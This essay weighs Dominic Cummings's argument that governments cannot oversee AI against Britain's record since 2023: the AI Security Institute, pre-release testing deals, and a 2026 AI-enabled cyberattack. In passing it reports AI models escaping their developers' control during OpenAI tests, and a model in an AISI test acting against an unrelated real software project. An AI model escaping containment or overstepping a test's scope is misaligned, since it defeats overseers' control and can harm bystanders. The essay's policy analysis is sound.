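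Cummings also tells of a biosecurity meeting he called in the summer of 2020, while working in government. Officials assured him that various dangers were impossible or ten years away. He had brought a young scientist without saying who he was. At the end Cummings asked for his opinion, and the scientist said he had personally done nearly all of the things they had described in the laboratory in the past two or three years.

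Failure on easy problems implies failure on hard ones only if both have the same cause. Few voters think about pathogen research, and Cummings says Western bureaucracies covered up what they had funded. Those failures came from inattention and bad incentives, and a harder problem that frightens voters may get more attention. Cummings partly accepts this. He wrote in 2023 that Whitehall could not move fast on AI without new money and a prime minister who made it a real personal priority, which leaves open what it could do with both.

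The vaccine programme supports the more hopeful reading, since producing a new vaccine within a year was surely harder than writing rules for AI laboratories. Cummings can reply that the Vaccine Taskforce was exempt from the normal rules, but this narrows his claim to ordinary government and concedes that a protected exception can succeed. Britain's medicines regulator, a permanent body, also judged the vaccine quickly, and its work resembles AI oversight more than the taskforce's purchasing does. But the manufacturers wanted approval and had every reason to supply the data. The programme is therefore poor evidence about whether a regulator could stop rich companies from doing what they want, as an AI regulator would sometimes have to.

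His list of failures also leaves out some successes. The 2019 essay mentions cars and planes only to say that people took time to adapt to them. Governments helped make flying very safe, but they learned from a long series of crashes. Whether that record is reassuring depends on how many survivable AI accidents there would be to learn from.

### Expertise inside the companies

In March 2023 Cummings wrote that almost all the top people in AI worked for companies, and that important staff had left GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He thought the state lacked the expertise even to buy what it needed, and he mocked the common assumption that it must have a secret programme. In *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* (2026), he blames Whitehall for pushing out brilliant people, who went to companies such as Anthropic.

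Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, makes a similar argument from other cases. Before the 2008 crash, few MPs, regulators or bank directors understood the financial derivatives that caused it, because almost all the knowledge was inside the firms that traded them. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, most lawmakers turned out not to understand bulk surveillance either. Rusbridger asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs could seriously question the AI companies, and it named one. That answer is only a chatbot's guess, though few people would expect a proper survey to find many.

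Governments can hire some of this expertise. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as a possible template for states that lack technical knowledge. Cummings's claim is therefore less true than it was in March 2023, although a government may know that a model is dangerous and still lack the power to stop it.

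He also tends to assume that where the experts work determines whether governments can oversee AI. In 2008 the firms that understood derivatives lost control of them anyway. And many of the experts inside AI companies want the state to act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress. Their request doesn't make officials competent, but it suggests that a regulator could find allies and informants among the people it oversees.

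### Shocks without reform

In the 2025 Pharos Lecture, Cummings said that neither the worst pandemic since 1918 nor the biggest European land war since Hitler had made Westminster change. He complains that after Covid the state even closed the sewage monitoring that tracked the spread of disease. In 2023 he grouped AI with Iraq, financial regulation, Covid and Ukraine.

Cummings chose all these cases because they went badly, but his own writing contains some that went better. Britain set up the Cabinet Office in wartime because, in his words, "the old Victorian system couldn't cope". The 2019 essay describes how America, panicked by the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite, built a new organisation outside the Pentagon to develop long-range missiles. Cummings wants to close the Cabinet Office and regrets that the Pentagon forgot what the missile programme had taught it, but both governments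 did reform under pressure.

Pressure to act can also produce bad reform. In 2023, Cummings predicted that politicians would move very quickly from ignoring AI to panicking about it, and that panic could make things worse because almost nobody in government knew what to do. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the British government struggling in October 2026 to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. This looks like the confusion Cummings expected, but when the people building AI disagree about its risks, a government's hesitation doesn't necessarily show that it is incapable.

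### Would bad regulation be worse than none?

Cummings bases his forecast about regulation on recent examples. He says the American health agencies obstructed rapid Covid testing despite enormous pressure for it. In his view, the European Union's data protection law, GDPR, was meant to hurt Google and Facebook but in some ways helped them. He expects AI rules to obstruct people trying to develop better drugs while doing nothing about dangers that officials don't understand. He also points out that "AI safety" can mean stopping chatbots from giving offence, preventing thousands or millions of deaths, or preventing human extinction, so a government could easily legislate about offensive chatbots and announce that it had made AI safe.

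One could accept all this and still argue that governments can oversee AI, provided they avoid rules that depend on the fine judgements they are bad at. They could forbid companies to test models with hacking skills on computers connected to the internet, or require permission for training runs above a certain size. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without being able to build a model. Such rules would stop some harmless work, so half of Cummings's complaint would stand, but they would not rely on officials to spot subtle dangers.

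Cummings would argue that open societies struggle to control general-purpose technologies. In 2023 he expected powerful models to become freely available and small enough for smartphones sooner than politicians thought. He also recalls that the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. Strict rules are therefore most useful while the most advanced AI needs a few enormous data centres, and become much harder to enforce once it no longer needs them.

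A simple principle can also be difficult to apply. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. To decide whether humans really controlled a particular system, an official would need the expertise that Cummings says government lacks.

MacCarthy and Beier argued for regulation after the summer's incidents. Most proposed safeguards apply when a company releases a model, but these models caused harm during development. OpenAI's researchers had used inadequate controls, left the models unmonitored, and given them enough time and computing power to keep trying until they escaped. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. They don't think companies can solve the problem alone. Dario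 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had urged the industry to pace its work, but a company that slows down while its rivals carry on could lose permanently. Each company therefore has a reason to continue, even if all would be safer going slower.

Cummings can object that someone in government would have to tell a sound protocol from an empty one. But leaving a dangerous model unmonitored is an obvious mistake, and an ordinary inspector might have caught it. Even a clumsily drafted rule can slow a race if it binds every competitor. His argument gives good reason to expect poor regulation, but much less reason to think it would be worse than leaving matters to companies that had just failed to contain their own models. If AI could be catastrophic, even a small reduction in the risk would justify a good deal of obstruction. He would have to show that regulation would not make catastrophe less likely,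 and the examples of delayed Covid tests and GDPR do not establish that.

### The case against racing China

Some people who expect superintelligence soon want the American state to play a much larger role. At Oxford, the physicist Shivaji Sondhi put to Cummings a plan associated with Amodei and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. The United States would race to gain a lead of perhaps two years over China. Superintelligent systems might make that lead equivalent to 20 or 50 years of ordinary progress, and America would then negotiate from strength.

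Cummings doubts that Washington could run a Manhattan Project for AI. The country that ran the original "doesn't exist anymore", he says, because people as able as its director, General Groves, now build companies like SpaceX and Stripe. His main objection, though, is that if America announced that it was building something to make all existing weapons irrelevant, China would take extreme measures to stop it rather than wait to hear America's terms. He compares this with the rising tensions that Thucydides described before the Peloponnesian War. During the Cuban missile crisis, governments misjudged each other badly and nearly lost control. Leaders today might have 20 minutes to decide, without knowing whether a rival government or its AI had written a statement or launched a cyberattack. He would rather calm the dispute over Taiwan.

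The 2019 essay strengthens this case with a point he didn't mention at Oxford, that spies can steal breakthroughs almost immediately. If they can, a two-year lead may not last two years. Cummings also expected the race to become very expensive. One analyst had taken the Manhattan Project's cost, about 1% of American GDP, as the most the country might spend on a single AI experiment. Cummings replied that money had never constrained Groves, and that a frightened America might spend five to eight times as much.

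Others share his starting point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, writes that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it. He was discussing "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that states should deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Its supporters hope these threats would keep the peace, but Cummings expects leaders to misread them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw two barely controlled races in June 2026, one between companies and one between superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement.

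Supporters of an AI race can ask what Cummings would do instead, since he thinks international agreements are "leaky at best" and his Soviet example suggests a rival might sign one and cheat. He has good reasons to think an open bid for dominance would be dangerous, but they do not show that China would hold back if America did.

### From a new global institution to "old regimes"

In 2019 Cummings wanted more work on safety and a new institution with global reach that could win the world's trust. He considered the United Nations "worse than useless" for this. He also thought that powerful people would have to learn different ways of getting things done, and that the public would have to overcome resistance from political insiders. He thought this would take a "weird alliance" of technical people, political renegades and ordinary voters.

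By March 2023 Cummings sympathised both with people who said AI would have to be regulated and with people who said regulation would be a car crash. He advised anyone with a good plan to make a second plan for getting governments to adopt it. In May 2026 he attacked mainstream politicians and commentators for believing both that AI was fake and that the state must totally control it. On 30 October he wrote that attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate AI would "probably generally do more harm than good". He also wrote that the destruction would be greater than optimists think, and that he hoped AI would speed up regime change because the old regimes were leading people towards violence and war. He called his own views "highly incoherent".

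This is less of a reversal than it seems, because he already distrusted existing institutions in 2019, and his complaint about "old regimes" leaves room for oversight by a new one. His estimate of the time available has changed. In 2019 he thought "we may have decades" before AGI arrived, long enough to build new institutions. By October 2026 he believed that machines were already producing better-than-human ideas in mathematics, physics and computer science. Replacing a political regime would take at least one election and probably several years of work afterwards. If AI is moving as fast as he says, the old regimes will have to deal with it in the meantime.

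## How the British state has handled AI since 2023

In March 2023 Cummings wrote that Whitehall could act fast on AI only if the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made it a top personal priority and found new money for it. Even then he saw only a partial solution, in which Sunak would copy the Vaccine Taskforce and hire someone who reported to him and whom officials had to obey. Cummings also wanted Number 10 to buy about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to give Britain "some leverage". The government had just announced that it might buy 3,000. He called the larger purchase unlikely, and he did not expect Number 10 to recover from what he considered a botched start.

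He was right about the chips. But Number 10 recovered much faster than he expected, using roughly the method he had recommended.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In April 2023, about a month after Cummings's post, the government announced a taskforce on large general-purpose AI models, with an initial £100 million. Ministers said they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth as its chair. Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly criticised the race to build AGI, reported to Sunak and the technology secretary. He recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, joined his advisory board. The unit soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

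Sunak seems to have been sincere about AI. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vetted jobs taken by former ministers described AI as "a significant priority" of his premiership and Sunak as the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Star traces the institute to a meeting in Number 10 that year, at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how quickly AI was advancing. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled.

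Cummings was too pessimistic about whether Number 10 would act, but his account of what action would require holds up well. Sunak gave AI his attention, new money and an outside leader with direct access to him, and he had a working team within months. One case can't show that all three were necessary, but it shows that the permanent system could make room for such a team without a pandemic, which Cummings had not conceded.

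Cummings's influence on the taskforce is harder to judge. In the March 2023 post he advised readers to follow a dozen Twitter accounts, including Hogarth's. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI in 2023 and now runs AISI with Nate Burnikell, had worked with Cummings for Michael Gove and then at Vote Leave. People from Cummings's circle therefore helped to build the institution, but this doesn't show that he proposed it, because by 2023 the Vaccine Taskforce was the obvious model for anyone in government who wanted something done quickly.

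### Public computing power

The state did buy more than 3,000 chips. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge called Dawn has about 1,000 from Intel. Together they have about a fifteenth of the number Cummings wanted, and most arrived two years after he asked for an urgent purchase.

Britain's plans for more computing power stopped and restarted, much like the interrupted defence project in Cummings's story, though the cause here was a change of government, not Treasury routine. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In January 2025 it accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which recommended increasing public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by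 2030. In June 2025 it promised £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the plan, also chaired ARIA, a research agency that Cummings had pushed for while in Number 10. ARIA shows Cummings's influence much more clearly than anything the state has done about AI safety.

It is less obvious that 100,000 chips would have been worth buying. Nvidia's best chips cost roughly $30,000 each in 2023, so the purchase would have come to about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. British researchers would certainly have used the chips, and the government might have traded computing time for favours. But a government that wants to test a company's unreleased model mainly needs the company's permission, and Britain would have had to buy the next generation of chips from the same American supplier.

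### What AISI can do

AISI is the best evidence that Whitehall has gained some of the expertise Cummings found missing in 2023. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). That month the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare criminal expertise. The Chancellor also told banks to prepare for a major security event, as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

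AISI also has something close to the direct line that Cummings wanted for technical people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. She told The Star that she lost sleep over the speed of the technology compared with "institutions like governments that have to respond". Her concern resembles Cummings's, though she was speaking from inside government.

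AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind in the world. The institute's exact budget is less clear. The Prime Minister's Office says the 2026 Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but this money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

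AISI makes mistakes too. In July 2026, during one of its tests, a model with internet access acted against a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and in October it published an investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. OpenAI had also lost control of models during tests that summer. Both organisations would have broken a simple rule against testing models with hacking skills on connected computers. The people running AISI's test were among the most expert officials in Britain, which suggests that moving expertise from companies into the state may not be enough.

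Parliament has had some trouble supervising the institute. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The incident is minor, but Cummings's remedies create more bodies like AISI, and somebody has to be able to question them. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that people inside AISI call it "a start-up in the government", but most start-ups do not have to answer to select committees.

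### Testing is not control

AISI can find that a model is dangerous but cannot stop a company from building or releasing it. Its website, alongside the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), describes it as a research organisation within a government department. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie was still urging Burnham to deliver it two years later.

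Britain's arrangement for testing new AI models before release is voluntary, so it does not guarantee AISI access. In September 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the company had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so at first this looked like Anthropic's own decision. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said this was "because they're American companies".

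Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied Washington, and on 12 October he announced that Britain would continue testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The government acted quickly, despite its reputation for slowness. Narayan credited a summit that King Charles had convened, though the seat Burnham had given him at the Cabinet table may also have helped. He was cautious about how long the deal would last because Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology", as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

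Dacombe calls the earlier arrangement a system of patronage, dependent on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the American government. Cummings's reforms seem unlikely to change this. Even if Burnham replaced every permanent secretary in Whitehall, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be American companies subject to American pressure. Better officials might have foreseen the problem or bargained more skilfully, but they would have started with just as little leverage. Cummings did see in 2023 that Britain needed leverage as well as competence, and his chips were an attempt to get some, though probably not the right kind.

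A law would supply some of the missing power. Parliament could require companies to submit their most powerful models for testing before selling them in Britain. But a company could respond by staying out of the British market, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. The law would therefore work only if companies wanted British customers enough to accept testing. They probably would for most products, but perhaps not for the most dangerous models, which matter most here.

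Britain also relies on AI companies to tell it what is happening in their research. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about how AI companies now use AI to build their next models. One of their main figures came from Anthropic, which said that its models had led 26% of its research work in August, with a human watching (repeated in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, Constantin, 2026). The day before the letter, Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. When Burnham discussed the letter with MPs, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026).

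The letter reached Burnham quickly. It said, while acknowledging high uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham read this passage to MPs the day after the letter was dated, and then published the whole text. In 2023 Cummings had described officials who understood what was coming but were stuck in a dysfunctional system, but on this occasion the system worked. Burnham also proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. However, the Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked" the companies to be transparent. He offered them AISI's help but did not announce a law to compel them.

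### The reorganisation of 2026

By 2026 ministers were talking about the state in terms close to Cummings's own. In his January speech *Move fast fix things*, Darren Jones, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, said Starmer had asked for "nothing short of a complete rewiring of the state". Jones admitted that earlier ministers in similar jobs had made similar promises and that the public did not believe them. Labour figures had already told the BBC privately that they shared Cummings's analysis. That is the best evidence that he influenced the reforms, although it concerns his diagnosis much more than any particular change.

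In July the government announced a merged Office for the PM and Cabinet, which goes some way towards the stronger centre Cummings wants. The office now houses an AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during Covid and later science minister. The taskforce borrows from the Covid-19 Taskforce, according to *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026). Ollie Ilott became head of the AI Taskforce in August (*Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, Civil Service World, 2026).

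A taskforce beside the prime minister, chaired by a scientist, looks very like something Cummings would have designed, but the idea need not have come from him. Vallance already knew the model from helping to create the Vaccine Taskforce. Ilott, a career official who previously directed AISI, is a counterexample to the official who moves from special educational needs to Chinese cyber operations, because the government kept him on the same subject and promoted him. It remains unclear whether the taskforce can overrule a department that resists it, which Cummings would say matters more than where it sits.

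The government has also appointed many other people and bodies to deal with AI. Narayan is the minister, and his job spans the Cabinet Office and a business and science department, according to a September letter from Byrne's committee. De Zoete and Burnikell run AISI. In October Narayan set up a separate task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, and in November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee with himself as chair. Each of these may be sensible, and by chairing the committee the prime minister is at least giving AI the priority that Cummings demanded. But it would be hard to say which of them people should call when something goes wrong. Cummings's team spent much of 2020 trying to give each problem one named owner to avoid this confusion.

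The treatment of top officials both supports and weakens Cummings's case. Civil Service World's *Be visible, be robust*, an open letter to a new Cabinet Secretary, counts three holders of the post in under eighteen months. It complains that ministers told civil servants to take risks and then swiftly ended the career of their most senior leader, Chris Wormald. Cummings had used Wormald's appointment as his example of promotion despite failure. Rapid turnover had reached the top of the civil service, but a prime minister had also removed the official whom Cummings portrays as far more powerful than any minister. The letter says reformers have already won the argument but doubts that anyone will carry out the reforms.

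### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after a cyberattack. People still received their pensions and benefits. The website for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was running again by 2 December, but online services for pensions and disability payments were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

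It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attack. Burnham told MPs he was confirming an "AI-enabled attack", while Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that the government had not said what the AI did or which agency had concluded that it was involved. The wider trend is clearer, since Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

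The government had plenty of warning. In January 2026 it admitted that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed over many years, and that it could not meet its target of securing every public body against known weaknesses by 2030. In October Narayan said that two pilot projects had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. A national plan to protect the wider economy has been delayed repeatedly, and officials now intend to publish it on 9 December. Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre had said that AI-assisted attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to get the basics right.

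This fits Cummings's diagnosis better than anything AISI has done. Whitehall knew about the problem, wrote plans and missed its own targets. Re:State's *The Scaling State*, a think tank report on government technology, finds a similar pattern in digital services, where the state has published many strategies but struggled to turn them into results. It looks for the causes in funding, procurement, accountability and ownership, which are close to the faults on Cummings's list. But investigators have not said how the attackers got in. If the attackers used an unknown flaw in a supplier's software, a well-run department might have suffered too. Keeping the payments going through a week of disruption was also an achievement.

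Burnham ordered an investigation, a review of lessons for the rest of government and a rapid check of every department's defences. His government is also taking a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament, which would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them only to review whether the new rules should cover the government's own services. Britain can apply its own security rules to government departments without anyone's permission, although it needs American cooperation to test American models.
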